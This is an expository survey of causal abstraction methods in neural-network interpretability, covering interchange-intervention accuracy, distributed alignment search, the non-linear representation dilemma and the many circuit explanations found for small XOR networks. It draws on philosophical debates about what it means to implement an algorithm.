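On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. The two results must match for every intervention that ω covers. Both translations may leave some cases undefined, such as the state in which h1 and h2 are both 1. But every setting of the algorithm's variables, and every intervention on the algorithm that we want to consider, must have a counterpart in the network. Otherwise one could leave out any part of the algorithm that was hard to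 match.

A **constructive abstraction** is an exact transformation in which each variable X in the algorithm has a separate group of network variables, Π_X. A rule π_X turns the group's values into a value of X. For the hand-built network, Π_B1 is the pair h1 and h2, and π_B1 gives 1 if they are equal. The groups and rules together determine τ and ω, so nobody can adjust τ and ω separately to make an experiment give the desired result.

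*Causal Abstraction* proves that any such grouping amounts to three simpler operations. For our network, we first drop the second hidden layer, which matches nothing in the algorithm. We then merge h1 and h2 into one variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and do the same for h3 and h4. Finally, we merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different".

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe that researchers have not agreed on which of several related definitions suits which situation. They propose a stricter definition, which requires not only that the results of interventions match, but also that each of the algorithm's mechanisms match particular mechanisms in the network. They leave open how often typical examples meet it.

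### Changing the coordinates

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of units, as Chalmers's condition on physical regions would also require. An example from the literature on rotations shows what can go wrong. A network should output true only if both of its inputs are 1, and its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

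The network outputs true if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1, 1) and less than 1.8 for every other input.

Suppose someone claims that h1 holds the first input and h2 the second. We run the network on (0, 1) but replace h1 with its value from (1, 1). The algorithm now has two true values, so it outputs true. But in the network h1 is 0.60 and h2 is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, and the output is false.

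If we rotate the hidden activations back by 20 degrees before making the swap, we get the original inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network correctly outputs true. The hidden layer contains both inputs, each spread over both units.

Geiger and colleagues call any such change of coordinates a **translation** if it can be undone. Intervening on a new coordinate usually means changing several units at once, by amounts that depend on their current values.

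*Causal Abstraction* requires two properties of any operation that counts as setting a variable in a network. Setting two different variables must have the same effect in either order, and setting one variable twice must leave only the later setting. The digits of a whole number behave this way. Changing the tens digit of 345 to 7 and the units digit to 2 gives 372 in either order. The digits therefore act as separate variables even though a machine may store the number as one quantity. Flipping a bit doesn't qualify, because a second flip undoes the first. A translation always yields operations with both properties.

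Under the full definition, a system L implements an algorithm H if some allowed translation T turns L into a model T(L) of which H is a constructive abstraction. This is called **abstraction-under-translation**. The translation gives L new coordinates, and the abstraction then groups them and matches the groups to H's variables. L must be a causal model too, so a physical system such as a brain has to be described as one before the definition applies.

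The definition doesn't specify which translations to allow. One could allow only rotations, all linear maps, or any invertible function, and the same network may implement an algorithm under one choice but not another.

### Searching for the right rotation

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for the two-check algorithm in a network that nobody had designed to contain it. They represented each object as a list of random numbers and trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples. After training, it got every answer right, including for objects that weren't in the training data.

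Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), works like this:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Choose a base input and one or more source inputs. Work out what the algorithm would output if B1, B2 or both took their values from the sources.
3. Run the network on all these inputs and multiply the activations of one layer by a rotation matrix R. Assign some of the new coordinates to B1, some to B2, and leave any others alone.
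4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the sources, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error.
6. Repeat with many other inputs.

If both checks take their values from sources, the new activations are

R⁻¹(rest of base + B1 part of source 1 + B2 part of source 2)

where each part is a piece of the rotated activations and R⁻¹ undoes the rotation. The score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the number of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's, divided by the number of swaps tried. The examples contained equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing would score about 0.50.

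The table gives the best scores in the first hidden layer. Besides the full algorithm, the team tried one whose only middle variable is B1 and one whose only middle variable is the identity of the first object. Both also solve the task, because their last step can compute whatever remains.

| Mapping | B1 and B2 | B1 only | First object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
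| Groups of neighboring units | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Single units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The perfect score came from a layer of 16 units, with eight coordinates for each check. With one coordinate for each, the score was 0.88. Both scores are the best of three runs, and they come from the data the team used to find the rotations, so they may be slightly too high.

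The algorithm that stores the first object scores hardly better than guessing. Unlike the B1-only algorithm, which is just the full algorithm with B2 ignored, it is a real alternative to the full one. DAS can therefore tell apart some algorithms with the same inputs and outputs.

The team found a rotation that worked perfectly but no good grouping of single units. They searched only groups of neighboring units, so their results don't rule out a good grouping. The single units nearest to the learned rotation did better than the best result of that search, so it missed at least one better grouping. The team estimated that an exhaustive search of a 32-unit layer would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, while DAS took around eight minutes.

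The rotations work less well in deeper layers. The best score for both checks falls to 0.67 in the second hidden layer and 0.53 in the third. No rotation could have achieved a perfect score in the third layer, so the low score there doesn't show that the network stops following the algorithm. The network computes its answer from the third layer by taking a weighted sum. After a swap, the coordinates for B1 and those for B2 each add a separate amount to this sum. Changing B1 from 0 to 1 should push the answer toward yes when B2 is 1 and toward no when B2 is 0. But the amount that B1's coordinates add doesn't depend on B2, so the change can't do both. The network therefore has to compare the two checks before the final sum, as the algorithm would lead us to expect.

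### When a perfect score is not enough

Even a perfect IIA doesn't show that a network has already computed a check. For example, a layer might only copy its four inputs. We could assign the copies of x1 and x2 to B1, with the rule that B1 is 1 if they are equal. Moving both copies from a source to a base also moves the relation between them. If the rest of the network solves the task, every swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The IIA is then 100 percent, although the comparison is made by our rule rather than by the layer.

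Geiger and colleagues found something like this in 2023 when they applied DAS to BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car, because "taxi" entails "car". In BERT's ninth layer, a rotation isolated this entailment relation between words with an IIA of 1.00. But a further rotation within the same coordinates picked out the identity of one of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The team concluded that BERT was storing the two words there, not the relation between them.

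The same test gave a different result on the pair-comparing network. When the team tried to isolate the identity of the first object within the coordinates for B1, the IIA never exceeded 0.51. They conclude that the network represents sameness itself and has discarded the objects' identities. This seems to be the study's strongest evidence that the network makes the first check early on, stronger than the perfect score. But the search only failed to find a rotation that isolates the object's identity, so the network might still store it in a form that rotations can't separate.

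The team also worried that DAS might find an algorithm where there was none, so they tried it on untrained networks with random weights. DAS never did better than guessing in small networks, but its scores rose when they made the hidden layer far larger than the 16 numbers that encode an input. They present the experiment as a check that DAS can't create entirely new behavior out of random structure. But with enough random units to choose from, even a rotation can begin to make a network follow an algorithm it never learned.

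A network may score just below 100 percent because it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. Strictly speaking, it then implements a slightly different algorithm, in which the check has an exception for that pair. It is natural to say that the network follows the simple algorithm and misrepresents the pair, but this means choosing a less accurate description over a more accurate one. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may better predict what the network will do, or that the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it.

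### A circuit that copies its answer

The same 2025 paper contains a test case for the definition. A second circuit takes the same four inputs and always gives the same answers as the two-check algorithm, but its gates are different:

- D1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- D2 is 1 if the two pairs agree in being the same or different. A single gate works this out directly from all four inputs.
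- C is a copy of D2.

Nothing in this circuit reads D1. The gate for D2 does all the work, and no gate checks the second pair on its own. Yet we can recode the circuit's middle variables as follows:

B1 = D1
B2 = XNOR(D1, D2)

If the pairs agree, the second pair matches exactly when the first does. In every case, the recoded B2 equals the check on the second pair. The recoding is also invertible, because D2 = XNOR(B1, B2). In the new coordinates, C is the XNOR of two variables instead of a copy of one, so the circuit has become the two-check algorithm.

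We can repeat the earlier swap with the same base and source.

| Run | D1 | D2 | Recoded B1 | Recoded B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with B1 from source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output changes from 0 to 1, as the algorithm predicts. But D2 was 0 in both runs, and moving D1 alone would have had no effect. The experimenter had to set D2 to 1, a value she got by calculating XNOR(B1, B2) when she converted the new values back. The circuit therefore output the result of a final comparison that she had made herself.

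To hold B1 at a fixed value for every input, she would have to replace a gate as well as overwrite a value. To set B1 to 1, she would fix D1 at 1 and replace the gate for D2 with one that checks whether A3 equals A4. To set B1 to 0, she would fix D1 at 0 and use a gate that checks whether A3 and A4 differ. These operations still behave like settings of a variable in the sense described earlier, since they work in any order and later ones replace earlier ones.

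Under the definition, this circuit implements the two-check algorithm if any invertible translation is allowed, and Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that. Anyone who knows the recoding can control the circuit perfectly by thinking in terms of B1 and B2, and can always work out what would have happened if one of the checks had come out differently. Geiger and colleagues grant only that the algorithm may not explain the circuit's success.

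Knowing whether a system really makes two separate checks would help us predict what else it can do. In one of their examples, a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we suppose she does it with two checks. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect her to be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, because she only needs to feed the arrows into the second check. The copying circuit gives us no reason to expect this, because it has no separate second check.

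This is a reasonable account of why the distinction matters, but the idle gate, D1, makes it hard to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm. If we remove D1, the circuit gives the same answers as before, since nothing reads D1. But it now has six binary variables and 64 settings, while the algorithm has seven and 128, so no mapping can cover them all. By the definition, the circuit no longer implements the algorithm. Which algorithm the circuit runs would then depend on a gate that affects nothing. D1 is much like the dial that Chalmers added to his rock, which provided extra states for a mapping to use.

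Lorenz and Tull's stricter condition wouldn't rule out the circuit if we applied it after the recoding, because every gate would already match. We could rule it out by requiring the mapping to pick out what the circuit itself uses, since the circuit doesn't use D1. Allowing only linear translations of D1 and D2 would also rule it out. The output only copies D2, so the translation would have to compare B1 with B2, and a linear map can't do that for the same reason the weighted sum in the trained network couldn't. This is a better argument for linear maps than their simplicity. When a rotation succeeds in the trained network's first layer, the later layers must be making the comparison. A non-linear map could make the comparison itself, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that non-linear maps reach high IIA on this task even in networks with random weights.

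## An untrained language model matched to an algorithm

A non-linear map can make a comparison that the network never makes, as happened with the circuit that copies its answer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel proved in 2025 that this problem is general. If a network solves a task and meets four other conditions, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some map matches the network to it. They also trained maps that got perfect scores on untrained language models with random weights.

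The team calls these maps alignment maps. They are the invertible changes of coordinates that Geiger and colleagues call translations.

### Five assumptions

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps a complete record of the input.
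- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that makes the network produce it, without a tie.
- The algorithm fits inside the network. Each of its variables needs a unit of its own, in the right order of layers, and every layer needs at least one unit to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The team proves that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, meet the second condition with probability 1 when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. This condition looks the hardest to meet, since networks can discard information. The team also fed 1.28 million random inputs to a trained network that compares pairs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third condition can fail, because some language models have words that no activation vector can make the top choice, but work the team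 cites suggests this is rarely a problem in practice.

The theorem covers only interchange interventions, including swaps from runs that already contain a swap. Researchers rarely test anything else.

### A lookup table for four inputs

To see how the proof works, suppose a network receives two bits and has to output whether they are the same. We want to match it to an algorithm that stores the first bit, then compares it with the second. We choose a layer with two units, the second of which is always 0. The rest of the network outputs "same" if the first unit is positive and "different" if it is negative.

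| Input | First unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | Same |
| 01 | −1 | Different |
| 10 | −2 | Different |
| 11 | 2 | Same |

This network finishes the comparison before this layer. No later layer compares two bits, so the algorithm seems to describe those layers badly.

To match them anyway, we number the inputs from 1 to 4 and set both new coordinates to the input's number. The activations for 00 become (1, 1), those for 01 become (2, 2), and so on. We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's stored bit. The bit is 0 if the coordinate is 1 or 2, and 1 if it is 3 or 4. We leave the second coordinate alone, so it still records which input the network received.

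Now we run the network on 01 and take the stored bit from 11. The first coordinate becomes 4 and the second stays at 2, which gives (4, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. In the algorithm, the stored bit and the second bit are now both 1, so the output should be "same". We therefore translate (4, 2) back into a positive activation that we haven't used yet, such as 5. We can do this for every possible swap:

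| Base input | Stored bit from 00 | From 01 | From 10 | From 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −4 |
| 01 | −5 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | −2 | −6 |
| 11 | −7 | −8 | 8 | 2 |

The map now passes every test. All sixteen numbers are different, so the map can be inverted, and every swap makes the network output what the algorithm predicts. But we got the twelve new entries by running the algorithm ourselves and writing down a number with the right sign for each. We could match the network to an algorithm that stores the second bit just by writing a different table.

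The four diagonal entries, 1, −1, −2 and 2, are the network's real activations, so we can't choose them. They have the right signs only because the network solves the task, which is why the theorem needs its fifth condition. The spare unit provides the second coordinate, which the map needs to preserve information about the base input.

The full proof builds such a map layer by layer, for any number of variables. Even with infinitely many inputs, the swaps are countable, while each output has a continuous region of activation vectors, so the table never runs out of unused entries. The limited precision of real computers does little to rule out such a map. A layer of 512 units with 16 bits each has up to 2⁸¹⁹² different activation vectors, far more than the swaps in an experiment require.

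### Perfect scores from random weights

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. The team therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. Each layer splits its input into two parts and adds to one part an amount calculated from the other, so subtracting that amount undoes the change. Adding layers or widening them makes the map more complex.

For language models, the team used the task of naming Juana rather than Kristi, and the algorithm that stores whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. They tested models from Pythia, a family whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Each map assigned half of the new coordinates in one of the model's middle layers to the stored pattern, and the team trained it with two passes through a million swaps. Only the two names in the sentence counted as possible answers, so guessing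 should score about 50 percent.

The maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent on models with random weights, at all four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, don't learn the task even when fully trained. The team could still match the trained versions to the algorithm, although less accurately than before training. They suspect that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, making it harder for the map to extract the information it needs. If so, the score depends on how easily the map can read a record of the sentence, and is weak evidence of whether the model has a method for choosing names.

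These networks can score 100 percent even though the theorem requires a network that solves the task, because an IIA test tries swaps between different inputs and so almost never uses the diagonal of the table. In the example with two bits, if the network got all four inputs wrong, the diagonal would have the wrong signs, but we could still fill in the other twelve entries correctly.

These models therefore don't meet the previous section's definition of implementation. That definition counts choosing an input as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm also have to agree when nobody swaps anything. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) add in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that IIA checks only the output, so a perfect score doesn't show that the intermediate variables match. Checking first that a model does the task rules out the untrained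 models, but it doesn't help with models that do the task, which are the ones whose algorithms people want to know.

The team also tested the largest model at different stages of its training. The model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost 100 percent at every stage, including before the first step. A map with four layers did nearly as well, but its score dipped at around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 percent only later in training. Linear maps scored close to 100 percent only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

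When the team repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random start, they found no good map for one of them. They attribute this to the training of the map, which can make no progress for thousands of steps and then suddenly improve. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no map exists.

### The pair-comparing network again

The team also retested the network that judges whether two pairs match. Linear maps gave much the same results as in the original experiment, with high scores in the first hidden layer and much lower ones in the third. With non-linear maps, the two-check algorithm scored almost 100 percent in all three layers. So the finding that the two checks are separate early in the network but not at the end depends on using linear maps. On a network with random weights, the most complex maps scored more than 80 percent,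 compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The score for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50 percent even with non-linear maps, which seems to contradict the theorem. To find out why, the team checked the map's score on its training swaps. It never got above 55 percent when trained on the usual 1.28 million swaps, but got more than 99 percent when trained on only 1,000, presumably by memorizing them. They conclude that a suitable map exists but that theirs was too small to represent it.

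This map would have to be so complex because the network's activations preserve the objects' identities only in very small differences. Among the sampled inputs, the closest two that gave different results on at least one of the checks were about 0.011 apart in the first hidden layer, while the closest two that gave the same results on both were only about 0.0006 apart. The ratio between these distances is about 19, compared with about 2 for the inputs themselves, so the network brings inputs with the same results relatively closer together.

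The original experiment found no rotation that isolated the first object's identity, which left open whether the network still stored it. This result suggests that it does, but in a form that later parts of the network probably don't use. Casey's theorem about noisy networks suggests a reason to discount such information, because a little noise in the activations would destroy it while leaving the two checks intact. However, only the size of the map ruled out the first-object algorithm here, and a larger map might have matched it.

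### Why the replies to Putnam don't help

The theorem's maps meet Chalmers's requirement that a mapping also hold for runs that didn't happen, since they work for every input and every swap. They also give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates, which resembles his requirement of separate parts. Geiger and colleagues therefore see the theorem as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument. They think it plausibly applies to all the causal accounts of implementation that philosophers have proposed.

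Requiring each variable to occupy its own group of physical units would block it. But that requirement would also exclude the network whose two inputs are merely rotated by 20 degrees, and almost everyone would say that its hidden layer contains both inputs.

The theorem's construction resembles Chalmers's box with the tape recorder. The theorem assumes that no two inputs share activations, so every layer contains a recording of the input, which the map translates into the algorithm's variables. Chalmers ruled out the tape recorder because changing one part of the box had no effect on how the others behaved. An alignment map avoids this problem because its parts are separate only in the map's coordinates, and changing one coordinate can alter every unit in the layer. When we swapped the stored bit in the example, the first unit went from −1 to 5, a value we had chosen for that exact combination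 of base and source.

Aaronson's reply, that a waterfall which "plays chess" contributes nothing to the chess, seems more useful here. In the main pair-comparison experiments, the non-linear map had ten layers, while the network being interpreted had three hidden ones. Anyone able to build a map of that size could solve the task without the network. In the untrained language models, the early layers provide a scrambled record of the sentence, and the later layers provide some fixed way of turning activations into words. The map has to do everything else, including computing which pattern the names follow.

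A trained model may well compute the pattern itself, in which case a complex map only has to find the result. But the map could instead compute the whole pattern, and both cases would give the same score.

### Assumptions about encoding

The team concludes that matching a network to an algorithm under some map is uninformative unless one also assumes something about how networks encode information. The strictest assumption is that each quantity has its own units. A looser one is that quantities lie along directions, which linear maps can find. Without either assumption, every network that performs its task well matches every algorithm for that task. But a strict assumption would miss any quantity that a network stores non-linearly. The team calls this the non-linear representation dilemma.

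They advise deciding case by case. A researcher with good reason to think that the network stores a quantity linearly should use linear maps, and one without such a reason has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. This is sensible, but good reasons to think so are hard to find, because most methods for finding out how a network stores a quantity already assume an answer.

In the experiment on the course of training, only the linear maps' scores followed the model's ability. The team says it is inclined to count this in favor of linear encoding but can't turn the intuition into an argument. The team also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that a linear map can pass the test by joining two directions that the model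 never connects.

The earlier argument for linear maps in the pair-comparing network probably still holds, because it concerns one step that no linear map can do and doesn't require networks to store everything linearly.

### Putting a price on the map

Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier about probes, which can also compute the answer themselves if they are powerful enough. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving each probe a control task in which every word has a random label. A probe can learn random labels only by memorizing them. If it gets 97 percent on parts of speech but 95 percent on random labels, its success on parts of speech is not very informative. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues suggested reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity instead of choosing a single probe. The same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed counting bits.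 Sending someone 1,000 yes-or-no labels might take 1,000 bits. If the recipient already has the activations, and a probe that takes 100 bits to describe predicts every label from them, the activations have saved 900 bits. If the probe takes 950 bits to describe, they have saved only 50.

The same choices now arise for alignment maps, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes. They are difficult partly because people can measure complexity in different ways. Linear maps are simple in that they can't compute much, but a rotation of a layer with 1,024 units has 523,776 adjustable angles. By that count, a small non-linear network might be simpler.

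Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training the same kind of map, on the same amount of data, for both the trained network and one with random weights. The score on the random network shows how much the map can do with little more than a record of the input, so only the improvement over that score counts as evidence. By this standard, the eight-layer map provides no evidence about the largest Pythia model, since it scores almost 100 percent in both cases, but the linear map does provide some. Aryaman Arora and colleagues had already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions on language models in 2024.

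Random weights are an imperfect baseline, however, because training changes how easily a map can read a network's activations. The smallest Pythia models, for example, became harder to match after training. A network trained on similar text but unable to do the task might be a fairer baseline. Any baseline can show only that training added something relevant to the task. If two rival algorithms both score much higher on the trained network than on the random one, the comparison gives no reason to prefer either.

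### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues, who are inclined to allow any map, accept the theorem's conclusion. They think the claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true and still explain little, as with the circuit that copies its answer. A good explanation should also help predict how a network will behave on other inputs or after more training. Researchers often have only a vague description of the task, so they can't list all the relevant inputs in advance.

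A lookup table is useless for this purpose because it has no entry for an input that we haven't numbered. But the trained maps weren't simple tables. Geiger and colleagues write that the team had striking difficulty finding suitable maps, and that even reversible networks couldn't learn them. That is true of the first-object algorithm, but in the other main experiments the maps did well on swaps that they hadn't been trained on. We therefore can't rely on the difficulty of finding a map to rule out bad ones.

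How well a map predicts depends on how new the test cases are. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them had appeared in training. The team repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names for training and testing. Even the complex map failed on the model with random weights, but it still scored 100 percent on the trained model, where a linear map did reasonably well.

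This is probably the best evidence that the two cases differ, but it doesn't show that the trained model computes the pattern itself. A model with random weights assigns each name an unrelated vector, so what a map learns about "Juana" can't help it with a name it wasn't trained on. Training gives the names' vectors something in common. A map could use this to compare the names itself, and it would then work for new names even if the model never compared them. The experiment shows that the map relies on something general in the trained model. Testing whether the model compares the names would require a map too weak to compare them itself.

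Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on prices in different currencies as evidence that good mappings predict new cases. The variables Huang and colleagues located helped predict how a model would perform, even on variants where other prediction methods can fail. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had fitted the new question to a procedure they already used.

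This is a better test than asking whether an algorithm predicts the right answer to a new question. If a network always answers correctly, every correct algorithm will predict its answers, so that test can't distinguish between the algorithms. An algorithm has to predict something less obvious, such as the effect of a swap on unfamiliar inputs or the cases in which the network will go wrong. But since Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, their success doesn't show that a more complex map would have predicted worse.

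### Disturbing what the mapping leaves out

In a 2026 paper, Méloux and colleagues collected ten simulated systems with generally accepted explanations and made broken versions by altering either the system or the explanation. They tested more than thirty ways of scoring explanations. Only scores based on interventions reliably distinguished the good explanations from the broken ones, and only if the experimenter also disturbed the variables that the explanation leaves out. Their own score, the causal abstraction error, includes such disturbances and passed every test. Its value could stabilize after as few as 30 sampled interventions.

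An explanation that leaves something out implies that the omitted part doesn't matter, so it makes sense to check that. But Méloux and colleagues built their mappings by hand, and a handmade mapping is much less likely to exploit a loophole than one a computer has optimized to pass the test. The lookup table might also pass this test. The two-check algorithm's answer depends only on the two checks. If both come from other inputs, the rest of the layer still comes from the base input, so a table that handles every swap already handles any leftover values from real runs.

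A stricter test would use values that never occur in real runs, or add a little noise to every unit. The table would fail such a test because it has no sensible value for an activation vector slightly off one of its entries. But good mappings can fail too. The mapping for the hand-built network, for example, fails when someone forces h1 and h2 both to 1.

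## Many algorithms fitted to one small network

Even a simple map can fit several algorithms to the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues matched the units of very small networks to logic gates. They found tens of thousands of explanations for a network with six hidden units.

### Trying every explanation

The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. Its task was XOR, which outputs 1 if two input bits differ and 0 if they match. The network was small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit, so the team could count all the explanations that worked instead of stopping at the first.

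One of the two usual strategies in interpretability is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. To imitate this strategy, the Grenoble team cut the network down in every possible way and ran each remaining piece on its own. Eighty-five of these pieces, or circuits, still computed XOR perfectly. The team went through each circuit layer by layer, listing every logic gate that a unit could stand for, given the gates already assigned to the units feeding it. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

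Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for its place in the network, as Geiger and colleagues did with the network that compares pairs. The team tried two algorithms for XOR:

- Check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether they are not both 1 (NAND), then output 1 if both checks succeed.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check succeeds.

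Both algorithms fit the network with an IIA of 100 percent, in 159 different ways altogether.

The team repeated the search on many other networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

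Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't reliably narrow the options to one.

### Two units that could swap roles

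A smaller network shows where some of these readings come from. Let u be the number of inputs that are 1, and let v = max(0, 2u − 1). The output is 3u − 2v, and we count an output above 0.5 as 1.

| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Both units increase with the number of 1s, so either could stand for OR or for AND, depending on where we put the threshold. If u counts as 1 above 0.5 and v counts as 1 above 2, then u is OR and v is AND. If u counts as 1 above 1.5 and v counts as 1 above 0.5, then u is AND and v is OR. Under both readings, the network outputs 1 exactly when OR is 1 and AND is 0, so both readings fit all four inputs.

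We can tell these two readings apart with an intervention. We run the network on 0, 0 but give v the value 1, which it takes on the input 0, 1. The output is −2, which counts as 0. If v were OR, this swap would set OR to 1 and leave AND at 0, so the output should have been 1. If v is AND, a value of 1 is below its threshold, so the output should still count as 0, as we observe. The reading with u as OR and v as AND also predicts the result of every other swap.

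The same thing happens in trained networks. The Grenoble team lists all 24 readings of one small circuit, and two of its units can swap roles in this way. The 24 readings use only six sets of thresholds. Readings with the same thresholds differ only in what some gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. For example, two units in the second layer have opposite values on every input, so we can say the output unit copies one of them or that it negates the other. We could use an interchange intervention to give the two units the same value and see what the output does.

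But the circuit-first search didn't require readings to pass interventions. The total of 45,543 therefore probably includes many that a stricter test would eliminate.

### When two algorithms are both right

The second search did use interventions, so its results are harder to dismiss. One response is that if two algorithms pass every test, nobody is entitled to say that the network runs either of them. The other is that several descriptions can be true together, just as a program that runs the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also runs the remainder version.

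The Grenoble team sets out both positions. They count two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units. This seems too strict, because some explanations that differ in these ways never disagree about anything that happens in the network.

Some of the algorithms differ only in their labels. In the network with u and v, we could call u "NOR" instead of "OR" by swapping its 0 and 1. The algorithm "OR and not AND" then becomes a different formula, "neither NOR nor AND". The team tried to exclude trivial variations like this, but one of its detailed examples still contains some. In that example, four of 56 formulas for XOR fit the network, in twelve places. Swapping labels reduces the four to two, which differ only in that one unnecessarily checks OR a second time.

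The team's two algorithms for XOR are not the same in this way, but both can still be true of one network. Suppose the first hidden layer has three units:

- p is 1 if only the first input is 1.
- q is 1 if only the second input is 1.
- r is 1 if both are.

In the second layer, one unit computes p + q + r, which is OR, and another computes 1 − r, which is NAND. The output adds these two and subtracts 1. The OR and NAND algorithm fits the second layer, and swapping either of its values always has the predicted effect. But the output simplifies to p + q, so an algorithm that checks, for each input, whether it is the only one equal to 1 fits the first layer just as well. Each algorithm omits steps that are included in a longer algorithm combining the two.

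Two explanations conflict when they predict different results for the same physical experiment, as the readings of u and v did. At most one of them can then be right. If they always agree, a researcher can say that the network implements both. Uniqueness therefore seems too strict a requirement for implementation, though she would need it to claim that the network runs one algorithm *rather than* the other. Dropping the requirement is safe only if the maps are simple, because with unrestricted maps every algorithm for the task would count as implemented.

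### Alternatives in larger networks

The Grenoble team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Others have since looked for alternative circuits in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that perform the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead found alternative circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so the choice between them would matter in practice.

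The number of alternatives may also depend on the question given to the model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Less surprisingly, different networks can also do the same task in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks all learned to track with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s. The smallest set of units that controlled the answer in more than 90 percent of swaps had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

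### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to get a definite answer by asking only whether two networks share an interpretation, without having to say what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

This definition handles the XOR examples well. "OR and not AND" is equivalent to "neither NOR nor AND", because a unit that can stand for OR can also stand for NOR. But "OR and not AND" is not equivalent to checking whether only one particular input is 1. The network with u and v implements "OR and not AND", but its two units depend only on how many inputs are 1, so they take the same values on 0, 1 as on 1, 0.

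Nobody can examine every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. To compare two networks, they make variants of one by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether its activations are more similar to a variant's or to the other network's. Two sets of activations are similar if linear maps can turn each into the other with little error. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be more similar only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always more similar, the score is 0.

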